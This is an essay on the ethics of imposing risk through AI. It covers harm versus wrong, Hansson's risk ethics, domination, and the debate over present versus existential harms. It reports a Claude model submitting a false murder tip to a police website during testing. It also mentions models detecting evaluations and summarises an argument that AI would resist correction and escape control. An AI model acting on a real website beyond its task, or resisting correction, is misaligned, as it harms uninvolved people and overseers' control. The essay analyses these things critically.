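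The remaining reason, that some ethical considerations are not about consequences, matters most. The best support for it is the difference between harming people and wronging them. To harm a woman is to set back her interests, for example by damaging her health or costing her money. To wrong her is to fail in a duty to her. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, mention the driver who speeds recklessly through a town and hits nobody, which may be a wrong without being a harm. (This is David Douglas, not the Heather Douglas who wrote about dioxins.)

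This helps with the question of whether a credit score can wrong someone it doesn't harm. Suppose a lender's AI model marks applicants down if people with the same first language have often failed to repay. One applicant loses points for this reason, but she earns enough to get the loan anyway, at the usual interest rate, and never finds out, so she is no worse off. Yet the lender judged her by what strangers had done, and would have turned her away on the same grounds if she had earned a little less. Many people would say the lender wronged her.

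Harm without wrong is common as well. When the company's model translates well for almost nothing, a freelance translator may lose half her income, which is a serious harm. But firms don't usually wrong their competitors by offering a cheaper service. The company may owe her nothing, even if the government ought to help her retrain. (If the company trained the model on her translations without permission, that is another matter.)

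Researchers often blur the distinction between harms and wrongs. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) criticises scholars for conflating the two and suggests how designers, engineers and policymakers could use the difference. According to a paper abstract on PhilPeople, a website where philosophers list their work, the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm". The abstract follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that wrongs, unlike harms, are moral matters by definition.

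### Widening "harm"

A defender of the risk framework can reply that the lender's assessor listed too few harms. The list should have included violated rights, whether or not they cost anyone money, and lost benefits, since people who miss out on a useful product are worse off than they could have been. Most of what the encyclopedia entry treats as separate from risk would then fit into the assessment. This approach also has a practical advantage, because large organisations already have risk registers with staff and budgets, and a rights violation that isn't on the register may never get anyone's attention. EU legislators did something similar when they included fundamental rights in a law based on risk.

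The easiest way to widen the definition of "harm" is to include the effects of ignoring people's rights, which Douglas and colleagues note may include distress to the victims or discrimination. But the woman with the loan never found out, so she felt no distress. The defender therefore has to say that the violation is a harm in itself, whatever its effects. Douglas and colleagues cite the ethicist Reid Blackman's warning that equating harms with wrongs obscures the cases in which an act is one but not the other.

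Another problem arises when assessors add up harms. Suppose the company's staff could secretly read 1,000 users' private conversations to find a fault that would otherwise leak those of 5,000. If each intrusion or leak counts as one unit of harm, the staff should read them. That is the wrong answer if privacy is a right that limits what may be done to reduce total harm. The assessor could avoid this result by counting an intrusion by staff as ten times as harmful as a leak. The calculation would then give the right answer, but only because the assessor had already decided what the company may do and chosen the weight to match.

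Counting lost benefits as harms has a similar problem, because it removes the difference between injuring people and failing to help them. A company whose model puts 20 people in hospital would be no worse than one that delays a medical model that would have kept 20 people out of hospital. Consequentialists can accept this, but most other people think the first company is more to blame.

So the wider sense of "harm" helps assessors include rights and missed benefits on the list. They still need to distinguish between harming, wronging and failing to help when they decide how each item should count.

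### Three definitions of ethical risk

Engineers often call the moral side of risk "ethical risk", but they don't agree on what it is. BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, defines it as the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely a hazard affects people. Ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. This definition leads designers to consider effects such as loneliness or distrust, which a crash test would miss. But because it is about harm, it gives them little reason to worry about the woman who got her loan.

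IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, defines ethical risk as a risk to the values that people in a culture use to judge right and wrong. This definition could cover the lender's treatment of the woman, because treating applicants as individuals is such a value. But that depends on which values a design team adopts, and a team that recognised only accuracy and efficiency would find nothing wrong with the model.

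Douglas and colleagues define ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause the people involved, including everyone the system affects, to fail in their ethical responsibilities to one another. If the lender has a duty to judge applicants on their own records, its model poses an ethical risk even to applicants who lose nothing by it. Under this definition, assessors must also identify who may fail in their responsibilities and who could complain.

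They apply it to a company that runs driverless taxis in a suburb. For each danger, they ask who makes the decisions, who benefits and who could get hurt. The developer decides how the cars drive. Passengers benefit from the ride and bear some of the danger, but they chose to get in. Pedestrians and other drivers bear some too, and they can't keep the taxis off their streets except by campaigning for a ban. This raises further questions about consent and domination. The developer has a responsibility to all of them to reduce the danger and to explain itself if something goes wrong.

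If a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian, the developer has to account for what happened, but it deserves blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and didn't take effective precautions. Suppose its engineers know that the cars often fail to detect people in dark clothes, and its managers keep the cars running at night anyway. The developer has failed the pedestrians even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt all winter.

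The condition about foresight causes trouble when nobody knows what a system will do. A developer that couldn't have foreseen an effect may not have failed in any responsibility, so even a disastrous effect might not count as an ethical risk. The natural solution is to say that developers also have a duty to investigate. But how much they should investigate depends on how likely they are to find a problem and how bad it could be, which are questions for a risk assessor. The definition also doesn't specify people's responsibilities, so two people who disagree about how many night-time tests the developer owes to pedestrians will also disagree about whether the developer is failing them.

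### Can emotions reveal what the numbers leave out?

In *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, Danielsen and Roeser (2025) argue that emotions can help assessors of AI's ethical risks notice whole categories of moral concern they could otherwise miss. They object that standard quantitative methods neglect justice, responsibility, autonomy and what it means to lead a good life. They also object that these methods hide other value judgments inside technical choices, such as the value that analysts assign to a year of healthy life.

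Danielsen and Roeser take their account of emotions mainly from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgments about things that matter to a person's flourishing. Grief for a friend, for example, is a response to the value of the friendship. They add, following the philosopher Soran Reader, that important human values come from needs. People need relationships, so they value trust, and they feel differently about someone who seems trustworthy and someone who doesn't. If this is right, an emotion can be evidence that something valuable is at stake even when there is no unit for measuring it.

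The main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From about 2005, the Dutch tax authorities used an automated system that singled out families with dual citizenship and non-Western immigrant backgrounds for extra scrutiny. If such a family made a tiny mistake in its paperwork, the authorities could blacklist it and demand enormous repayments. Many families were ruined, marriages broke up, and the authorities took many children away from their parents. For years nobody in government responded. A parliamentary committee eventually called its report "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government fell over the scandal in 2021. In 2025, many families were still waiting for compensation.

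Danielsen and Roeser object to using statistics about groups to predict what individuals will do. They object even more to punishing people on that basis, since it reverses the presumption of innocence. They believe compassion could have alerted officials to the injustice.

Numbers may not have been the problem, though. Someone could have counted the families who had made only trivial mistakes, or compared the repayments with the sums in error, and either figure should have been alarming. But an official has to see that such things matter before thinking to count them, and an official who felt for the families would have been more likely to see it. So the case lends some support to the view that emotions help people notice what is at stake. It lends much less to Danielsen and Roeser's claim that people must make such decisions because AI has no needs and therefore can't grasp human values.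 The Dutch officials had needs and emotions, and the scandal still lasted for years.

Emotions can also make things worse. Danielsen and Roeser link the Dutch measures to growing hostility to immigrants, and concede that culture and personal experience can bias what people feel. They recommend "emotional deliberation", in which people reflect critically on their emotions, and suggest that works of art can prompt it. But people who do this need some standard for preferring compassion to suspicion. Danielsen and Roeser appeal to the equal dignity of every person, which is a good standard, but it is a moral principle that someone who felt no compassion could still apply.

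Emotions are an even less reliable guide to how likely something is. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. They point out that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so one terrible story can make such deaths seem more frequent than they are.

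They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This doesn't show that extinction is the smallest problem. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to dangers they haven't experienced. If so, the public would stay fairly calm about extinction whether or not the danger was real.

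### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Experts disagree about extinction too. Some researchers stress harms that people already suffer because of AI, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and misinformation. Others stress existential risk, which in this debate usually means the risk of AI leading to human extinction. The dispute became prominent in 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial that year told people to stop talking about "AI doomsday" and deal with the risks AI poses today.

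Part of the disagreement is about whose suffering deserves attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is perhaps a more central concern for people in affluent and peaceful societies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the global North of trying to minimise future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of harm that was under way before today's language models.

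The ethics of AI also concerns evidence. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academic papers make catastrophe seem plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large research databases, and found 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates and discarded 78 papers based on their abstracts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 110, and they dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 81.

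A considerable share of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed link the loss of control over AI to consciousness, sentience or similar qualities, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. Many calculate dates or probabilities for a catastrophe, which the reviewers think makes speculation look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. The reviewers conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", or problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise.

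The criticism of the papers may well be fair, but the conclusion goes further than the review supports. As Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, the two databases don't include every scientific view, and much of this debate takes place in books and blogs, so the sample may miss the best arguments. The search is also more than two years old, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes AI as "advancing massively" since sceptics first tried to end the discussion.

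More importantly, the usual argument for catastrophe doesn't need conscious machines. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise it roughly as follows:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do, so a system may end up with goals that conflict with ours.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and gains resources, so the system would probably resist correction.
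3. AI that can improve itself might quickly become far more capable than people.
4. People would then be unable to regain control.

Each step is open to dispute, but showing that machines will never be sentient would not refute any of them. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second route to catastrophe that does not require anyone to lose control of a machine, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

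Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, responds to the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. One of Price's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the real chance at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that for a danger to eight billion people, even the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, is only a very crude upper limit on what we should accept. On this view, critics can't ignore catastrophe just because they find the arguments for it weak; they need to be extremely confident that it won't happen. The philosopher Herman Cappelen and two co-authors likewise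 argue that people who dismiss the danger rely on "survival stories" that are just as speculative.

If tiny probabilities are enough, however, anyone could block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price agrees that this worry is reasonable in general but thinks it is irrelevant here, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Bareis and colleagues distrust such estimates, so Price's reply depends on how reliable the estimates are. The principle is a reason to take catastrophe seriously but not to neglect present harms, and Price wants researchers to work on both.

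### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics reply that in practice people won't work on both. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention to one possible future leaves less for other issues. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, critics claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards future systems. The critics claim that these effects then draw attention away from harm that AI does today.

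They find little evidence for either step. The launch of ChatGPT, for example, explains the rise in investment better than warnings about extinction do. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.) Bareis and colleagues cite California's SB 1047 as a sign that the catastrophe narrative was shaping policy. The bill would have made companies responsible for reducing catastrophic risks from their models. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the governor vetoed it while signing several bills on current problems such as deepfakes.

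In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

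| What participants rated | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

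The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about immediate harm. Only the 0.42-point fall in May looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

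This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or job losses. But *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post from the side that takes catastrophe seriously, goes too far when it concludes from this that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The participants read a few headlines once, and since they rated each danger on its own scale, they never had to give up concern about one to express concern about another. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi concludes only that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

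Organisations sometimes have to choose between working on catastrophic risks and working on other ethical problems. If a company has 1,000 hours for testing, checking whether its model could help people make weapons leaves less time to check whether it makes lonely users lonelier. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be such trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

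When money is short, existing obligations matter as well as expected harm. The Dutch government owes compensation to the families it ruined, and would still owe it even if the same money could prevent more suffering by funding research on AI catastrophes. Similarly, a man who owes his neighbour £500 can't cancel the debt by giving the money to a hospital. A charity that has wronged nobody is much freer to spend its money wherever it expects to do the most good.

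## When is it permissible to expose others to a risk from AI?

Releasing its general-purpose model would be a risk imposition by the company, because it would expose other people to possible harm, even though most of them would never be harmed. People impose risks on each other all day, for example by driving or by going to work with a cold, and much of this is plainly permissible. It is surprisingly hard to explain why, and harder to say whether the same explanation applies to releasing the model.

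Moral philosophers have mostly developed their theories for acts whose results are known, and left uncertainty to decision theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives an example of what this division leaves out. Two people stand on a high building. One throws a brick at somebody below, and the other throws a brick without checking whether anybody is there. If the first has poor aim, both acts might be equally likely to kill someone, but they are still different wrongs, and a list of outcomes and probabilities doesn't show why.

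### Expected value

Consequentialists usually deal with risk by choosing the act with the highest expected value. The encyclopedia entry gives two cases in which this seems to go wrong.

If we must accept either a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die or a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first option and 0.0005 for the second. Anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the second. Many sensible people would choose the first, to avoid the larger disaster. If their reason is that fifty deaths at once could destroy a village, a consequentialist can count the loss of the village as a further harm. But if they are simply more cautious about large losses, the calculation cannot account for their caution.

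The other case concerns fairness. Suppose we must expose either one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed or a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 100 × 0.01 = 1 in the second. To minimize expected deaths, we would have to choose the very likely death of one person to save a tenth of a life on average, but most people would spread the danger across the hundred.

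The usual defence of expected value is that it works out best in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts this for some decisions. (Hansson also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so the two texts are not independent.) If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, chance evens out over so many accidents and about 100 fewer people will die. But chance doesn't even out in a one-off decision about a rare event. Grouping many decisions together helps, but some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are so large that no number of other decisions could make up for them. The same would be true of a catastrophe from AI.

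Hansson adds that expected value can be the wrong guide even when following it reliably saves lives. In the example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman can fix the leak, with a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas to 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him. This is less convincing than the case of the hundred people, since refusing leads to about nine more expected deaths. Many of us would want to know whether the repairman volunteered, which the calculation also leaves out.

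Adding up everyone's gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the total risk to health. The neighbours bear all of that risk but receive only a small share of the benefits. The same could be true of an AI data centre, or of a model that makes office workers in one country more productive and pensioners in another easier for criminals to defraud.

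### Rights against risk

A rights-based theory protects the neighbours better, but it faces a question from the philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate someone's rights. I have a right that you don't kill me. If I also have a right that you do nothing that raises my chance of death at all, and you have the same right, neither of us may drive in the other's town. A right this strict would make social life impossible and forbid every AI release, even a spam filter that might delete an urgent message from a hospital.

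The obvious way for a theory of rights to permit small risks is to set a limit, so that only risks above, say, 1 in 100,000 violate anyone's rights. Nozick pointed out that such a limit fits badly with the traditional view, on which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. People who hold that view must explain why they ignore tiny probabilities of large harms but not tiny harms. Hansson concedes that a slight chance of a serious harm differs from a slight harm, but he finds nothing in the theory of rights that determines where to set the limit.

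A limit on the risk from each act would also let risks add up. If 100 AI companies each expose me to a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of death, each stays under the limit, but together they expose me to a risk of about 1 in 1,100. I can hardly say which of them has violated my right.

### Prospects or outcomes?

Contractualists look for rules that everyone affected accepts, or could reasonably accept. Actual consent can't be a general requirement because, as Hansson notes, any resident of a town could then veto his driving there, and he could veto their use of coal to heat their homes. Hypothetical consent avoids these vetoes but leaves open what people would agree to. Since some people are more cautious than others, Hansson sees no single rule for handling risk that all of them would adopt.

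We can also choose whether to judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt (philosophers call this *ex ante* contractualism) or by how people fare afterwards (*ex post*). In the earlier example, 2 million people asked the company's model medical questions, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of ending up in hospital. Suppose the model also saves each of them a few hours of waiting for routine answers. By the *ex ante* standard, using the model may be worth the risk for every user, since people take similar risks to go shopping.

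The release looks much worse when judged by outcomes. About twenty people a year will go to hospital. Many contractualists compare complaints one by one instead of adding them up, and a patient's complaint about a week in hospital is much stronger than anyone else's about losing a few hours. On this view, the company must not release the model. But the same reasoning would ban delivery vans, because a van will eventually kill a pedestrian and no customer's late parcel is as bad as that. Judging by outcomes therefore has most of the same difficulties as a strict right.

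Judging by prospects can reward a company for not investigating who is at risk. Suppose all the admissions will come from 200 users with a rare disorder, each of whom has a 1 in 10 chance of a hospital stay. The expected total is still twenty, but once the company knows this, the risk to those 200 people far outweighs the benefit to them, and it must at least warn them. A company that never looks for such groups can go on saying that everyone faces the same tiny risk. We therefore have to judge prospects by the evidence the company ought to have collected, not only by what it knows.

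This view may also permit too much. Suppose the company could improve the model for everyone by picking one user at random each year and showing that person's private conversations to strangers. Before anyone is picked, each user might expect to gain on average. But an employee would then have to expose a particular woman's secrets, and the fact that anyone could have been picked is a poor justification to give her.

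### Hansson's overridable right

Hansson proposes starting from a right that has exceptions. Everyone has a *prima facie* right, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to a risk of harm to their health or property through other people's actions. We then have to work out what overrides it, which Hansson calls the exemption problem. He gets to his answer by trying out increasingly refined rules:

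1. *The benefits outweigh the risk.* This would allow the Swedish factory to endanger its neighbours for everyone else's profit.
2. *The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk.* This would ban nearly all traffic, because I gain nothing from most of the strangers who drive past me.
3. *The person benefits from a system in which people run the same risk for each other.* I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me by driving, and we both gain. But this doesn't cover exchanges of different risks. I may live near a factory that makes something you use, while you live near one that makes something I use.
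4. *The person benefits from a social system of risk-taking as a whole.* This covers the factories. It would also allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only just better off than it would be outside society.
5. *The system also has to be equitable,* so that each exposed person gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson endorses the last rule as a preliminary proposal that still needs to be made more specific. In an ordinary risk-benefit analysis, a company has to show that a risk is worth accepting overall, but under Hansson's rule it has to give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith. Those reasons override the right without cancelling it, so the company may still owe her a warning beforehand or help if she is harmed.

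The rule is about a whole practice, so it needs a condition that Hansson leaves implicit, namely that the conduct being defended is part of that practice. A drunk driver can't defend himself by pointing out that road traffic benefits everybody, because drunk driving isn't part of the practice that people have reason to accept. Likewise, an AI company has to show both that the practice is fair and that its own conduct is part of it.

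Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, passes this test much less easily than driving does. Most people at risk from cars also drive, ride in buses or eat food delivered by lorry. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the people they put at risk can't expose them to anything comparable in return. The benefits are uneven too. A programmer may do twice as much work with a model, while a freelance translator loses half her income. No one can opt out, since even a farmer who has never owned a computer can lose his savings if criminals use a model to break into his bank.

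Unevenness alone doesn't make the practice unfair, however. People under a flight path put up with noise and a slight danger from planes they may never board, and few of us think air travel is wrong. We expect airlines to take great care and to pay if a plane crashes into a house, and we expect the people underneath to gain something from an economy that has airports. AI companies could meet similar conditions. For instance, they could insure themselves against large accidents, and governments could tax some of the profits and spend the money on people who have lost their jobs.

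Compensating the victims would be difficult because often nobody could identify them. Hansson describes three chemicals that each give cancer to 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so every victim is known. The second raises the leukaemia rate from 1% to 1.5%. That increase is visible, but no doctor can say which 5 of the 15 patients became ill because of the chemical. The third raises the lung cancer rate from 10% to 10.5%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. If talking to a chatbot raised the rate of depression by half a percentage point, five in every 1,000 users would be victims, but neither they nor the company could tell who they were.

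A deeper problem is that Hansson's rule depends on whether the system works to each person's advantage, and for frontier AI we don't know. This is partly because we can't foresee the future and partly because people disagree about which alternative to compare the system with. A person could be better off than in a world without AI but worse off than in one where companies had spent five more years on testing. The rule doesn't specify which comparison to use. I think the second is fairer, because an exposed person can reasonably ask why the company didn't choose a safer way to produce the same benefits. But using it makes the rule much more demanding than Hansson's wording requires.

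### The false tip

Hansson later turned this approach into a three-step procedure in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis* (2018). The analyst first identifies who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed to the risk. One person can have several of these roles. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations, such as people who are exposed but have no say and nothing to gain. Finally, the analyst weighs the risks and benefits for each person, examines how fairly they are distributed, and asks whose rights and whose power are involved.

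On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date Anthropic told them as 7 October.

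| | Decided? | Stood to benefit? | Exposed to what? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by learning how to improve its model | Embarrassment, perhaps legal trouble |
| Users of later Claude models | No | Perhaps | Nothing in this case |
| Detectives | No | No more than anyone else | Wasted work |
| The victim's family | No | No more than anyone else | False hope and distress |
| Anyone the tip might have pointed to | No | No more than anyone else | Suspicion, questioning |

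The last three rows are the ones to worry about because the people in them had no say, had little to gain and couldn't object to an exercise they didn't know about. In their statement, the police made a similar point by reminding technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incident, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites, and concludes that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems correct for the tip, but it describes only the outcome. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50% chance that it will collapse. If the bridge holds, the engineer was lucky, but the decision was still wrong. Likewise, the fact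 that a spam filter happened to catch the tip doesn't show that it was all right to let a model use pages where real people might act on what it wrote.

How wrong it was depends on what Anthropic could have foreseen. The chance of an incident on any one page may have been tiny. But if it was 1 in 10,000 and the model worked through 20,000 pages, the chance of at least one incident would be about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). Anyone who runs an exercise on that scale should consider the total risk rather than the risk per page.

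In Anthropic's favour, testing on real websites may reveal more than testing on copies, particularly as models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and what a developer learns could protect people later. This is a reasonable argument for some realistic testing, but a weak one for testing without the knowledge of the websites' operators, since Anthropic could have asked permission, used copies of the most sensitive pages or stopped the model from submitting forms. Hansson's right is overridden only when there are sufficient reasons for exposing the particular person to the risk, and it is hard to think of a sufficient reason that Anthropic could have given the victim's family.

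### Living at someone else's mercy

The three roles also point to a problem that has little to do with harm. Even if a developer is kind, tests every model thoroughly and never hurts anyone, the public may still depend entirely on its good will. The developer could drop a safeguard overnight to save money, and nobody outside could stop it or even find out.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. A person is dominated if someone can interfere in their life without being answerable to them. The standard example is a slave with a gentle master. Even if the master never uses the whip, the slave is still unfree and has to hope that the master stays in a good mood. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) apply the idea to risk and argue that exposing people to danger can wrong them in this way even when the danger never materialises.

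Dependence is not always domination. A passenger's life depends on the pilot, but the pilot has to hold a licence, follow rules and answer to investigators, and can't try out a new manoeuvre on a whim. Domination and danger therefore need different remedies. Better engineering lowers the risk but doesn't reduce the developer's power. Outside inspectors, a right to complain and courts that can order a company to stop would reduce that power, even if the model stayed just as dangerous.

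Reducing physical danger and keeping developers accountable can conflict. Suppose a city of a million people must choose between an unaccountable developer whose model gives each resident a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death and an accountable one whose model gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 1 with the first and 100 with the second. I would choose the unaccountable developer and then try to make it accountable. Domination is a real complaint, but it doesn't always outweigh physical danger. It does explain why people who are told that a risk is very small can still reasonably object that they weren't asked.

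### One user or millions?

Developers also have the power to decide how cautiously a model behaves when it acts for other people. But it isn't always clear whether an AI system takes risks on behalf of the individual user or of the developer (or regulator) who controls how thousands of copies behave. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). It matters because an attitude to risk that is reasonable in one case can be unreasonable across many.

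Suppose a doctor has one course of a scarce drug and several dying patients. She can give the full dose to one patient, who will certainly survive. Or she can divide it among three, who have a 50% chance of all surviving because the local strain of the infection is weak enough, and will otherwise all die. Dividing the drug saves 1.5 people on average. But a cautious doctor making this decision once can reasonably prefer to save one person for certain, and if she asks an AI model for advice, she may want it to share her caution.

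The risk looks different to a developer whose model advises 100 such doctors in 100 towns, each with its own strain. If the model is always cautious, 100 patients survive. If it always recommends dividing the drug, about 150 will probably survive, and the chance that fewer than 100 survive is less than 1 in 2,000. Dividing the drug is therefore almost a sure thing for the developer, even though it is a frightening gamble for each doctor. Caution is reasonable for each doctor alone, but if the model always recommends it, about 50 more patients will probably die.

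This case for going by expected value assumes that the towns' strains are independent of each other. If the same strain has infected all 100 towns, dividing the drug is a single gamble, equally likely to save 300 people or nobody, and the developer has at least as much reason for caution as any one doctor. Copies of an AI model often pose the same problem, because they share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes. A user can sensibly ignore a slight chance that tomorrow's update is faulty, but the developer can't, because a fault that affects one user may affect them all.

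Taking the developer's side of the problem has a drawback too, because the model then overrides choices that doctors and patients were entitled to make. A partial solution is to let people choose their own level of caution when they bear the risk, as when a patient decides between two treatments, and to look at the combined effect when the risk falls on others. This won't settle the case of the doctor, who is choosing for her patients, and I doubt any single setting would be right for all the users of a general-purpose model.

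### The charge of gambling with lives

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 raised all of these questions. Coxon, a researcher who had previously trained models at OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the dangers and carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

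Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly the next day and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. This is his personal estimate, and it is far higher than what many other researchers believe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is too favorable to AI companies in one respect, because airline passengers agree to fly, while the public has not agreed to take this risk.

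The word "gambling" suggests staking something for one's own gain, and Hansson remarks that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or someone else's to earn myself a fortune. The staff of AI companies risk their own lives as well as other people's, since they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, unlike factory owners who live upwind of the smoke. But they stand to gain far more than most people if things go well. Axios reported that Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

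Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and set out his own position in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the view that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. He is right, so how people build AI matters as much as whether they build it. But this doesn't fully answer Coxon, because reducing a risk doesn't settle whether it is permissible to impose it, just as slowing down doesn't settle whether a driver may drive on the pavement.

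One defence of building AI despite the risk is its expected benefits. Amodei writes in the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it. Even if the benefits are as large as Amodei hopes, they would be worth very different amounts to different people.

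A man of 75 might have a 40% chance of dying in the next ten years, and a girl of ten a 0.2% chance. If fast development of AI halved both figures through better medicine but added a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the man's chance of dying would fall to 24% and the girl's would rise to about 5%. This would give him an excellent reason to want fast development and her an excellent reason to object. She will want those medicines eventually, but she can wait twenty years for them. Averaging the risk over the whole population would hide her complaint, but on Hansson's view the companies have to answer it.

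The most influential defence inside the companies seems to be that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would take over. Amodei argues that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian states, and that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by showing that responsible practices are possible and pushing competitors to copy them. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon describes the same reasoning more critically, saying that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so think they must do it themselves.

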